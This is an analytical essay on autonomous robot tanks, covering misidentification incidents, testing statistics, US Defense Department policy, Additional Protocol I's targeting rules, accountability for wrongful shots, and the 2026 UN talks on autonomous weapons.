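
The Patriot record can't provide an error rate for robot tanks, because air defence is easier in some ways. Radar can measure an object's speed and height against an open sky, friendly aircraft usually carry transponders, and crews don't have to check for surrender when the target is a missile. On the village road, buildings and trees block the view, and farmers' pickups don't carry transponders.

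Air defence leaves less time to decide than tank combat does, though. The Patriot crew believed that a missile was about to hit them. A robot tank has no crew on board, so it can often wait and risk only the machine, unless it is protecting soldiers or civilians nearby. An army that copied Patriot's emphasis on firing early would give up one of the robot's main advantages.

Troops also fire on their own side when no classification software is involved. Three days after the Tornado's loss, a British Challenger 2 tank fired on another outside Basra, killing two soldiers, according to the Select Committee on Public Accounts' *Twenty-First Report*. On 23 March, an American A-10 aircraft fired on US Marines at Nasiriyah. The U.S. Air Force's *Friendly fire investigation findings released* (2004) attributes this partly to poor communications and a battle plan that had changed during the fighting.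 Investigators concluded that the pilots had acted appropriately on the information they had, and other investigators reached a similar conclusion about the Patriot crew. These cases don't show whether people or machines make such mistakes more often, but a fair test of a robot tank would have to compare it with soldiers in the same situations.

Misidentification of friendly aircraft has continued with equipment newer than that used in 2003. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down one American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025). Nobody died. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the incidents to several factors and notes that an earlier Houthi drone and missile attack had put extra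 stress on the ship's crew and equipment.

### The argument from computability

Englert and colleagues argue that even a robot with complete and accurate information could not always do the right thing. Their argument depends on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will stop or run forever on a given input. No program can do this in every case.

The proof assumes that such a program, A, exists. A programmer could then use it to build another program, A′, which takes a program's code and uses A to predict whether that program would stop if given its own code as input. A′ runs forever if the prediction is "stops" and stops if it is "runs forever". Given its own code, A′ would stop if and only if it ran forever, which is impossible, so A cannot exist.

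Englert and colleagues prove that no program can always determine whether a piece of software will ever carry out a particular instruction, even if that software finishes quickly on every input. They take any program B and build a fast program that runs B for as many steps as its own input is long, then carries out a marked instruction only if B has stopped by then. Some input triggers the instruction if and only if B eventually stops, so a program that could always tell whether the instruction will be carried out would also solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

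Their friend-or-foe example applies this to weapons. In a future where computers drive all vehicles, terrorists have crashed whole convoys by tampering with the control software. The army sends drones to land on suspicious cars, buses and lorries and inspect their programs. A drone must use deadly force if, and only if, the program is malicious. Whatever software the drone uses, there will be some programs that it judges wrongly or never finishes judging, even though there is a right answer and the drone can read every line of the code.

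The mathematics is sound, but it has little bearing on a robot tank on a village road. It shows only that every method fails on at least one program, however strange. Englert and colleagues accept that such cases might be rare and artificial, but point out that even defining a "typical" case is difficult. The robot's rules require facts such as "in zone" and "hands raised", and a finite set of defeasible rules always yields an answer from those, so the robot doesn't need to predict what an arbitrary program will do. The crew outside the village are in danger because a hand may be two or three pixels across, not because of the halting problem.

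A robot can also stop calculating after a set time and hold fire. This lets the designer choose which kind of mistake the robot might make when it runs out of time. It doesn't contradict the theorem, since holding fire may be the wrong choice, as it would be for a drone sitting on a malicious lorry. Englert and colleagues expressly make no claim about whether a person could do better, so their argument is not a reason to prefer human soldiers.

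The theorem matters more for the people who inspect weapons. No tool can determine, for every control program, whether it contains an instruction that would one day fire on civilians. But a computer can check a finished proof step by step, even where no method could be sure of finding one. Inspectors can therefore reasonably ask the manufacturer for the proof and reject software that is too convoluted to have one. Englert and colleagues worry that governments could misuse their result to excuse an unlawful killing as mathematically unavoidable. The result would not excuse a missed surrender, which better sensors or a lower threshold might have prevented.

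### Rare situations in field trials

Proofs cannot show how well a recogniser works, so an army has to measure that in trials. Finding rare failures takes many tests. If a robot misses one surrender in 1,000, a trial with 1,000 staged surrenders has a 37 per cent chance of revealing no failures. To be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 staged surrenders without a failure. The general formula is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> ≤ 0.05, where p is the failure rate they want to rule out and n is the number of staged surrenders, so n is roughly 3 divided by p.

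These figures are also valid only if the trials resemble the war. Twelve yes-or-no conditions, such as rain, dusk, smoke and a damaged lens, make 4,096 combinations, so 3,000 trials would leave at least 1,096 untried. Testers could concentrate on the most likely combinations, but they would have to know what the next battlefield will be like. The Patriot tests should have shown this danger, because the criteria were better suited to places with many anti-radiation missiles than to Iraq. A software update could also change how the recogniser behaves, so results from the old version might not apply to the new one.

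Simulators make it affordable to test large numbers of cases. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, concluded in 2005 that evaluating a whole Patriot battalion required simulators loaded with realistic types and numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft. But a simulator can produce only what someone has put into it. Hawley quotes a Defense Science Board recommendation that crews train on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". Testers could set surprises for a robot too, preferably ones devised by people who did not write its rules.

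Some engineers see the number of possible situations as a reason to give up on rules. Husain and Porter (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence Approaches To UCAV Autonomy*, argue that designers of uncrewed combat aircraft can't imagine every scenario, let alone write a rule for each. They also point out that a new sensor could force designers to rewrite many rules. Husain worked for SparkCognition, an artificial intelligence company, so he had a professional interest in the alternative, a neural network that learns what to do.

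Their objection is much stronger against flying an aircraft by rules than against holding fire by rules. Rule set A needs no list of scenarios, because it forbids fire whenever the robot cannot prove that the target is a military objective. With a learned controller, designers would still have to find out what it does in situations that nobody imagined, and Husain and Porter admit that they may be unable to guarantee its behavior there. They therefore put a fixed filter after the network to block any action outside set limits. On a weapon, this filter would work much like Arkin's governor, and designers would have to write and test its rules too.

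### Opponents who know the rules

An opponent can also create situations that would otherwise be rare. Anyone who learns that a robot always holds fire under certain conditions has a reason to fake them. Human soldiers face the same problem. A US military record in the Document Afterlives collection describes an Iraqi soldier who came out of a building with a white flag on his rifle, then lowered the weapon and fired.

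Robots may be easier than soldiers to deceive repeatedly. Soldiers who have seen a trick can warn the next patrol, but every robot with the same software makes the same mistake until somebody changes the software. An army can keep its robots at a distance, pass doubtful cases to a person and accept that it will sometimes lose a robot. It can't solve the problem by removing the protection for people who surrender, since most of them really are surrendering.

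Husain and Porter see human-style unpredictability as an advantage because it makes a weapon harder to counter. That may be true of a robot's route or patrol times, but unpredictability would be a serious fault in the decision to fire. Commanders and lawyers could not know what they were approving, and a successful test would be weak evidence of how the robot would behave on its next mission. A designer can let the robot vary its movements while keeping the rules on firing fixed.

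### What the US military requires

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers both remotely driven and autonomous armed vehicles, and sets guidelines meant to make failures less likely and less harmful. Army Recognition's *US DoD updates autonomy in weapons system directive* explains that the department requires extensive testing and review for every weapon system. Unless exempt, autonomous weapons also need a review by senior officials before development and again before deployment. How a robot tank is classified can therefore determine whether senior officials review it.

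Testing doesn't relieve the people who use the weapon of their duties. Commanders and operators must still take appropriate care and follow the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement, according to an official news report, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023). The next section covers the legal review of new weapons, which is a separate requirement.

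As of March 2026, the policy had last been updated in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). On 5 June, a presidential memorandum ordered the defence secretary to issue a new version within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the existing definitions. Even a yearly review is slow for weapons that change through software updates.

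American targeting doctrine is moving towards less human involvement. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes a revision, approved in April 2026, that anticipates systems in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it. The document suggests that the speed of future wars may require fully autonomous systems, but acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official said that the department's current AI does not select or strike targets by itself. A person monitoring an action started by AI would have less control than the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, because the crew had to decide to fire, while the monitor would have to notice a mistake and stop the weapon in time.

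## The law of war and responsibility for the decision

Lawyers disagree about whether the law of war requires a person to decide on each shot or only requires people to use the weapon responsibly. The main text in the dispute is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and sets rules for attacks in wars between states. Russia and Ukraine are parties. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it, and India, Israel and Turkey are not parties either. Many of its rules still bind these four countries as customary law, though states disagree about which ones.

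### The treaty's rules on the village road

Article 52 limits attacks to military objectives, so distinction allows the robot tank to attack the advancing enemy tank. Article 51 forbids attacks on civilians and indiscriminate attacks, including those with a weapon that its users cannot direct at a specific military objective. A robot that fired at every flagged pickup in the earlier traffic example would attack about 29 harmless trucks for every 19 armed ones. The treaty sets no acceptable error rate, but a weapon that picks the wrong truck more often than the right one is hardly aimed at military objectives, even if every shell hits the truck the robot aimed at.

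Article 41 protects anyone who "is recognized or who, in the circumstances, should be recognized" as hors de combat, so failing to notice the surrendering crew's raised hands is no excuse if the attacker should have noticed them. It would be fairer to judge this by what an attacker who took all feasible precautions would have recognised than by what the robot's own camera could detect, since an army could otherwise reduce its duties by buying a worse camera.

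Article 41 also requires people who surrender to express their intention clearly. A crew knows roughly which gestures human soldiers will recognise as surrender, but can't know which ones a robot has been trained to recognise.

Article 40 forbids conducting hostilities on the basis that there will be no survivors. A lawyer could argue that an army breaches this rule if it knowingly sends out a robot that cannot detect surrender. Long-range artillery is lawful although it cannot detect surrender either, but its crews usually fire at people who have had no chance to surrender to them. A robot tank may meet enemies at distances where people do surrender.

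Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, and must choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise incidental harm. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective, that the law specially protects it, or that the incidental harm would be excessive. They must also warn civilians whom the attack may affect, unless circumstances do not permit.

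The United Kingdom and several other states interpret the duty to do everything "feasible" to verify a target as a duty to do what is practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. Nobody would expect soldiers under fire to drive closer to a pickup to identify it, but sending a robot closer would risk only the machine. The duty may therefore require more from an army that uses robots.

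The choice of weapon affects how long the robot has to cancel an attack. A tank shell crosses a kilometre in about a second, so the last chance to spare a crew who have just raised their hands comes before the shot. An operator can steer some guided missiles away after launch.

Proportionality depends on the harm and advantage that the attacker expected, given the information reasonably available at the time, so a casualty count alone cannot establish whether a robot complied. The attack on the enemy tank may have been lawful even if it killed a villager whom nobody could have detected, and a robot that fires into a crowded road may have acted unlawfully even if by luck it hurts nobody.

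### How much doubt protects a person

Article 50 requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Article 52 contains a similar presumption for objects normally used for civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. It does not mention vehicles, but the presumption arguably covers a farmer's pickup too.

States disagree about how much doubt is enough. When the United Kingdom ratified the treaty, it declared that the rule on persons applies only where substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the available information. It added that the rule does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops, and France made a similar statement about troop safety. These declarations would be of little use for a robot tank guarding an empty stretch of road, because it has no troops to protect.

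The US Department of Defense maintained in its law of war manual, first published in 2015, that customary law contained no legal presumption of civilian status. It reversed this position in July 2023. Under the revised manual, commanders are to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives.

Rule set A, which forbids fire unless the robot can prove a military objective, fits the revised manual better than rule set B, but it does not define doubt. Once both labels pass the threshold, defeasible logic treats a mounted gun scored at 0.97 and a family scored at 0.81 as opposing evidence of equal weight. A British lawyer might ask whether the weaker label amounts to substantial doubt. No state has published a percentage for this, so whoever sets the thresholds, including a software engineer, is interpreting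 the law.

### Legal review before use

Article 36 requires each party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The United States is not bound by Article 36 but has reviewed the legality of its weapons under its own policy since the 1970s.

A legal reviewer assessing a rifle can study the bullet and the wound it causes, and leave the choice of target to the soldier. In an autonomous robot tank, the software makes part of that choice, so the reviewer needs the recogniser's test results, the rules, the thresholds and a description of where the army intends to use it. The same robot might pass review for use on an empty desert border but fail for use on a road outside a village. This restriction protects the villagers only if the commander receives it as a condition of use.

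Article 36 does not specify when an updated weapon becomes a new one. An update that changes how the robot selects targets can matter as much as a new gun, so a fresh review would be sensible. A commander who changes the rules of engagement every week could not wait for a full weapons review each time, but a legal adviser could rerun the test cases.

Reviewers may also have little time. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a Pentagon memorandum of 28 September 2026 on weapons against drones. The memorandum calls for reviewers to finish legal reviews within 10 days of receiving the required information, and bars the armed services from repeating a safety review unless a material change creates new risk. It does not cover robot tanks. If reviewers of robot tanks had the same deadline, they might have time to read a good test file but not to stage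 the roughly 3,000 surrenders needed to show a low failure rate.

### Whether the law regulates the result or the decision

On one reading, the rules of attack regulate results and the care people take to achieve them. Articles 51 and 52 forbid attacks on civilians without specifying who or what must identify the target. The duty to verify targets requires attackers to do everything feasible, so if software ever distinguished soldiers from farmers more reliably than a gunner does, requiring a gunner to make the distinction could endanger farmers and might even breach that duty. A person still decides on the attack, because a commander chooses when and where to activate the robot. Armies have long used weapons, such as missile interceptors, that need no human decision at the moment of firing.

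The United States' law of war manual places the legal duties on the people who use a weapon and does not require the weapon to make legal judgements. *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) quotes an American submission to the UN talks stating that humanitarian law "continues to apply fully" to autonomous weapons.

The opposing reading requires a human judgement close to the time of attack. The duties in Article 57 belong to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which means people. Proportionality also requires someone to have expected a particular harm and anticipated a particular advantage. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) points out that a person operating an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where. Suppose a commander activates the robot at dawn, and at noon it fires on an enemy tank beside a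 bus that was still in the depot when he did so. He weighed the risks of the mission, but not the value of this shot against the risk to the passengers. On this reading, he has not met his duties even if nobody on the bus is hurt.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as one attack. Article 49 defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", which could mean each shot or the whole operation. If the whole operation is one attack, a careful decision at the start may cover everything the robot does during it. If each shot is an attack, a person has to judge each one, or at least foresee it in enough detail to judge it beforehand.

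The treaty's wording better supports the first reading for distinction, because whether a target is a tank does not depend on who identifies it. It better supports the second for proportionality, which depends on circumstances that can change within minutes. The two readings differ less when the robot is active only briefly. If a commander closes the road, checks it and activates the robot for ten minutes against tanks alone, his judgement is still recent when the robot fires. If he leaves it there for a week, he is relying on the software to judge circumstances he never considered.

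### The freedom to hold fire

Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky, two Israeli law professors, accept for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons may be more precise than soldiers and follow the law better. They still object to them, out of concern that even perfectly engineered weapons would "systematically apply force to the full extent legally authorized".

The law of war permits force against lawful targets but does not require it, so soldiers can spare people they could lawfully kill. Shany and Shereshevsky regard this freedom as fundamental to human dignity and to keeping some humanity in war. They conclude that using autonomous weapons without meaningful human control may conflict with the law's humanitarian purpose, even if every shot complies with its rules.

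An enemy conscript washing his shirt at a pump, with his rifle out of reach, is generally a lawful target because he is neither surrendering nor wounded. A soldier who saw him might still let him finish. George Orwell described sparing an enemy soldier in the Spanish Civil War who was running along a trench holding up his trousers.

Arkin's prototype attacked every enemy target that passed its checks, so it had no freedom to hold fire. If a rule permits a robot to fire without requiring it, the robot also needs a policy for when to fire, and the simplest is to fire whenever the rule allows it.

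A designer could write restraint into the rules by forbidding fire on an unarmed soldier who poses no immediate threat. The robot would then spare the conscript more consistently than tired infantrymen would. This answers part of the objection, because the conscript survives either way. But the designer can show mercy only to kinds of people described in advance, while Orwell held his fire partly because he saw a particular man holding up his trousers. How much that difference matters depends on whether the value lies in the lives spared or in somebody being free to spare them.

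The freedom that lets people show more mercy than the law requires also lets them break the law. A world of machines that always obeyed might have fewer acts of mercy and fewer massacres. Shany and Shereshevsky take no position on whether machines would outperform people, so we cannot tell from their argument alone whether that world would be less cruel than one in which people make the decisions.

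Shany and Shereshevsky are more cautious in their legal claim than in their moral one. They find some support for requiring human control in the general principles of humanitarian law, and more in human rights law. Lawyers usually give humanitarian law precedence in combat because it is more specific. Shany and Shereshevsky suggest that human rights law could take precedence for concerns that nobody anticipated when states wrote the humanitarian treaties. They call meaningful human control a "new and potentially revolutionary" requirement, and so concede that the existing treaties do not plainly contain it.

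### Arkin's case for delegation

Arkin argues that robots could eventually behave better in war than soldiers do. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can wait to be sure of a target. It feels no fear or anger. It might also combine information from many sensors faster than a person can, and it could report crimes committed by the soldiers beside it.

He also mentions what psychologists call scenario fulfilment, in which people under stress fit new information into a story they already believe. His example is the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, after its crew mistook the climbing airliner for an attacking fighter. Software has a similar problem when it favours one interpretation and discards evidence against it, as when the single threshold excluded the evidence of raised hands.

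Evidence of soldiers' conduct supports Arkin's argument. In a 2006 US Army mental-health survey of troops in Iraq, about 10 per cent admitted mistreating civilians, for instance by hitting them or damaging their property unnecessarily. Soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to do so. The survey was anonymous but relied on soldiers' admissions, so the true share may be higher.

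But some of the benefits don't require autonomy. An operator sitting 10 kilometres away can also wait before firing, because an enemy shot would hit only the robot. Autonomy removes the operator's anger, tiredness and loyalty to threatened comrades, but also the operator's ability to recognise a surrender that the software has missed. Nobody has published a comparison of robots and soldiers in the same realistic situations, so Arkin's case is still a forecast.

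Critics argue that letting a machine kill a person because he matches a description violates his dignity, since no one appreciates that a human life is at stake. Defenders can answer that landmines also kill without anyone appreciating this, and that a pilot bombing a building at night may never think about the people inside. These examples show that ordinary war also violates dignity, but spreading the practice could still do harm, and many countries have banned anti-personnel mines.

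The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes and helps develop the law of war, emphasises predictability. *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report carried by WFTV, describes how the Committee contrasts an autonomous weapon with a bullet, whose path a shooter can foresee. Written rules remove some of this unpredictability because the same facts always produce the same verdict, but they can't make the recogniser's output on a dusty road predictable.

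A third worry is that leaders may start wars more readily when they have fewer soldiers to lose. This applies almost as strongly to remotely controlled robots, which also keep soldiers out of danger. Autonomy also lets an army fight with many more vehicles than it has operators to drive them. But a small country that could defend its border with robots might deter an invasion. There isn't enough evidence to say which effect would be larger.

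### Who answers for a wrongful shot

Suppose the robot tank has killed the surrendering crew. Investigators would look at the decisions of at least four people.

| Person | Decision | Possible fault |
|---|---|---|
| Rule author | Wrote the rules and priorities | Left out the ban on firing at people who surrender |
| Recogniser developer | Trained and tested the software | Claimed that it could detect surrender without testing it |
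| Commander | Chose the road, the hours and the rules | Knew of poor test results and sent the robot anyway |
| Operator | Watched the video and could stop the robot | Saw the raised hands and let it fire |

The lawyer who approved the rules and the officials who reviewed the weapon could also be at fault. But everyone may have acted reasonably. The developer may have reported honestly that the recogniser misses 5 per cent of surrenders, the commander may have judged surrender unlikely, and the operator may have had only two seconds to react.

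Criminal law deals poorly with a string of small misjudgements. The main war crimes require intent or knowledge, or on some views recklessness, and such misjudgements may involve none of these. Article 86 of Additional Protocol I makes commanders answerable in some circumstances for failing to prevent crimes by subordinates, but this does not cover a robot's actions, because a robot is not a person and cannot commit a crime. A commander can still be guilty of his own crime if he knowingly uses the robot to kill people who surrender.

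The state remains responsible even when no individual is guilty. Under Article 91, a party to the conflict is responsible for everything its forces do and must pay compensation for breaches when the case demands it. A family in the enemy country may find it hard to collect this compensation. Shany and Shereshevsky leave responsibility out of their own argument but cite several proposals to strengthen it, including a form of liability for commanders and a separate scheme of "war torts". These are civil claims for harm that a weapon causes without anyone committing a crime.

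Manufacturers can be difficult to sue. American courts partly protect military contractors if their equipment followed government-approved specifications and they warned the government of dangers they knew about. A developer may also try to prevent certain uses by contract. The Pentagon wanted its suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. In early 2026, the AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that removed safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded with what the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls unprecedented coercive actions. An army that insists on deciding how to use a model has less reason to blame the supplier for the result.

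### The responsibility advisor

Arkin's design includes a responsibility advisor, a component that informs the commander and operator before the mission what they will be answerable for if they deploy the robot. The robot cannot use lethal force unless they explicitly accept this responsibility. The advisor also notifies them of changes to the rules, such as a prohibition that someone has switched off.

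It also manages overrides during the mission. One person can stop the robot from firing, as with an emergency stop, but overruling its refusal to fire takes two people, who each need a code and must accept responsibility for the shot. The difference makes sense because a wrongly cancelled shot can usually be taken later.

The advisor makes it harder for a commander to claim afterwards that he didn't know the robot was armed or which rules it had. But if the developer never tested how the recogniser handles surrender, the advisor can't show the commander how large a risk he is accepting responsibility for. His acceptance would mean more if the advisor gave him test results and a few worked cases, such as the pickup with the family, rather than a page of conditions to scroll through.

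### What the log can prove

After the shooting, investigators could read the robot's log. A logged derivation can prove which facts the rules received, which rules applied, which priorities settled conflicts between them, and what the verdict was. If the log is complete and unaltered, it can also prove which version of the rules the robot was running and who had authorised that version.

Investigators can also change a fact and run the rules again. For the surrendering crew, they could add "hands raised" to the logged facts. If the verdict changes to hold fire, the rules would have protected the crew, and the fault lies in the recogniser, its threshold or the decision to rely on them. If the verdict is still to fire, the fault lies in the rules.

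The log cannot prove that the facts it records were true. It is also misleading if it records only the labels that passed the threshold, because it would then omit a rejected label such as "hands raised, 0.55". A useful log would keep the rejected labels and their scores, the thresholds and the video.

The robot's log cannot show that someone was negligent, because negligence depends on what that person knew and could reasonably have done. The army that owns the robot also owns the log, and the government of those killed may never see it.

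### Supervision at speed

An operator who can stop the robot is a real safeguard only if he has time to notice a mistake. Suppose he supervises six robots, each of which detects a possible target ten times an hour. That makes one alert a minute on average. If a proper look takes 40 seconds and the alerts arrive at random, there is about a 49 per cent chance that another arrives before he finishes with the first. He can then keep the second robot waiting or shorten his look at the first.

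If the robot needs approval to fire, it waits until the operator gets to the neglected alert, and the delay endangers any troops it is protecting. If it fires unless he stops it, the neglected alert endangers whoever is in front of the gun. The second arrangement saves time when the operator is busiest, which is also when he is least able to catch a mistake.

Having enough time isn't sufficient either, as the Patriot crew showed when they trusted the symbol on their screen. Shany and Shereshevsky mention critics who argue that automation bias, people's tendency to defer to a machine's suggestions, can make human control nominal. Yet in their revised targeting doctrine, American military planners expect AI to shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it and to "increase the tempo of operations", according to a Bloomberg News report carried by NDTV. A Pentagon official told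 Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, but that could be true even if the person approved one target every few seconds.

A designer can give the operator more time to decide by making the robot wait a fixed period before firing, limiting the number of robots per person, or requiring approval whenever the evidence conflicts. Each measure gives up some of the speed the army bought the robot for.

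### Command instead of control

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, accept that people cannot supervise capable robots move by move, and argue that armies should stop trying. They propose command in place of "meaningful human control", which they say assumes machines with little autonomy and a person who micromanages them.

Hepworth and colleagues take the distinction between command and control from Australian military doctrine. A commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, and uses them to make decisions and lead. Control is narrower and concerns how others carry out orders. Many Western armies practise mission command, in which a commander states the purpose of an operation, the result wanted and the risk he will accept, and lets subordinates decide how to achieve it. Hepworth and colleagues would extend mission command to robots, though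 they answer "yes and no" when they ask whether a machine can meet several of its principles.

The proposal lets a commander make the human decision carefully, before the robot leaves, and it matches how armies already use rules of engagement. But mission command, which gives subordinates freedom in how they carry out orders, works among people because a lieutenant understands the purpose of an order, notices when circumstances have defeated that purpose, and can face a court martial for killing prisoners. The robot tank has only its rules of engagement. If a commander gives it the freedom he would give a lieutenant, he remains accountable for decisions that neither he nor any other accountable person made.

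The label matters less than what the commander has to specify. Telling a platoon to "stop enemy armour and keep the villagers safe" is good mission command, but the same instruction is nearly useless for a defeasible theory. Someone has to turn it into zones, thresholds and priorities, and exercises much of the judgement in doing so.

### Mission instructions with legal force

In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (November 2026) propose attaching the commander's authority to the robot's software. They start from what they call the legal attribution gap, which is that existing technical standards can establish that an AI agent exists and had permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it, under what authority it acted or whether anyone validly granted that authority.

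Their solution has three main parts. A registry links each AI system to an identified legal person. A "smart legal instrument", a legal document that software can also execute, sets out what the system may do, and cryptography ties the document to the system. While the system runs, the software checks each act against the document, including the legislation and court decisions in force at that moment. They define AI agents to include autonomous weapons, and they treat a military mission plan as one possible instrument, with an "Accountable Officer" in the chain of command.

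For the robot tank, such a mission plan could name the officer who authorised it, the hours and zone in which the authority is valid, and the rules of engagement then in force. If the commander withdrew a permission at noon, a shot at five past twelve would have no valid authority, and anyone reading the record could see this. This goes further than the mission orders of the Naval Postgraduate School, because the robot would have to check the approval itself.

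Blycha and colleagues also want a way to revoke an agent's authority, which they call a legal kill switch. A robot tank that has lost its connection would not receive the revocation. If its authority expired after an hour, say, the robot could not act on a cancelled order for longer than that. But an enemy could then stop the robot from firing by jamming its connection for more than an hour.

The architecture shows whose authority the robot acted under, but not whether the crew were surrendering. Blycha and colleagues list defence use among the limits of their proposal and empirical validation among its open questions.

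### American policy in December 2026

The Pentagon first issued its directive on autonomy in weapon systems in 2012. The 2023 version requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". The appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation, and the directive does not require a person to approve every shot.

In June the president ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, a deadline that passed around 3 September. According to the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, the new version should ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command. No updated text seems to have become public by early December, so the 2023 version is the latest one known, though the department may have written a newer one without publishing it. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's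 plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), officials have disclosed little about how they apply the directive to particular weapons.

The short deadline worried US senator Ruben Gallego (2026), who asked in a letter how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons from firing on American troops. He warned that foreign adversaries might trigger such incidents by manipulating systems that the military had fielded too quickly.

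Compliance with the Pentagon's softer guidelines is uneven. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarises an October report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The office surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Most had taken at least first steps to follow the guidelines, but four said their project's requirements did not align with them, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor their system after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, and 10 projects are too few to represent the rest. The Pentagon division that teaches the guidelines had filled only three of its 10 posts by February.

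The department is reorganising itself to field more of these weapons. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a memorandum of 30 September that sets out a path to an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. Army guidance issued the next day calls for autonomous armour units and faster fielding of autonomous combat vehicles by the 2028 budget year. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the project's leaders had set near-term deadlines for the command by 2 December. The army could therefore, within about two years, have armed vehicles that count as autonomous weapons, under a directive whose next version nobody outside the government has seen.

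### The UN weapons talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its separate protocols restrict weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so one country can block a new protocol.

Before the review conference of November 2026, a group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument without settling whether it would be binding. They had also agreed on a definition, which covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life" without intervention by their operator. Lundgren and Wood, who quote the definition, consider it too broad because a weapon that attacks only equipment can also kill people, for instance with falling debris. Hepworth and colleagues note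 that the experts have also replaced "meaningful human control" with "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The new phrase leaves more room for both readings of the law, which probably helped countries to agree on it.

Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama asked the conference to open negotiations on binding rules. About 100 countries wanted such rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Ukraine was among the countries that supported a protocol or would have accepted one, according to the Ukrainian outlet LB.ua, citing the Guardian. Ukraine's position is notable because it has the most experience of armed ground robots, though it gives up little by taking this position as long as Russia prevents agreement.

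The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. The experts have two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and insisted that a binding treaty was still possible (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026). The UN secretary-general had wanted a treaty finished by the end of 2026. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a ban, called the mandate watered down.

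The Red Cross regretted the outcome. It wants a treaty to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict all others. The restrictions it suggested in 2021 include limits on where and for how long such weapons operate, their use only where no civilians are present, and human supervision with time to intervene. Under those rules, an army might still use a robot tank against enemy armour on an empty plain, but it could not leave one to decide for itself when to fire on the road outside the village.

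Countries that want a treaty could also negotiate one elsewhere. The Red Cross points to an October resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, which 163 states supported in a UN General Assembly committee. The Assembly votes by majority, so Russia and the United States could not block talks there. But they could refuse to join the treaty, which would then not bind two of the armies most likely to build such robots.
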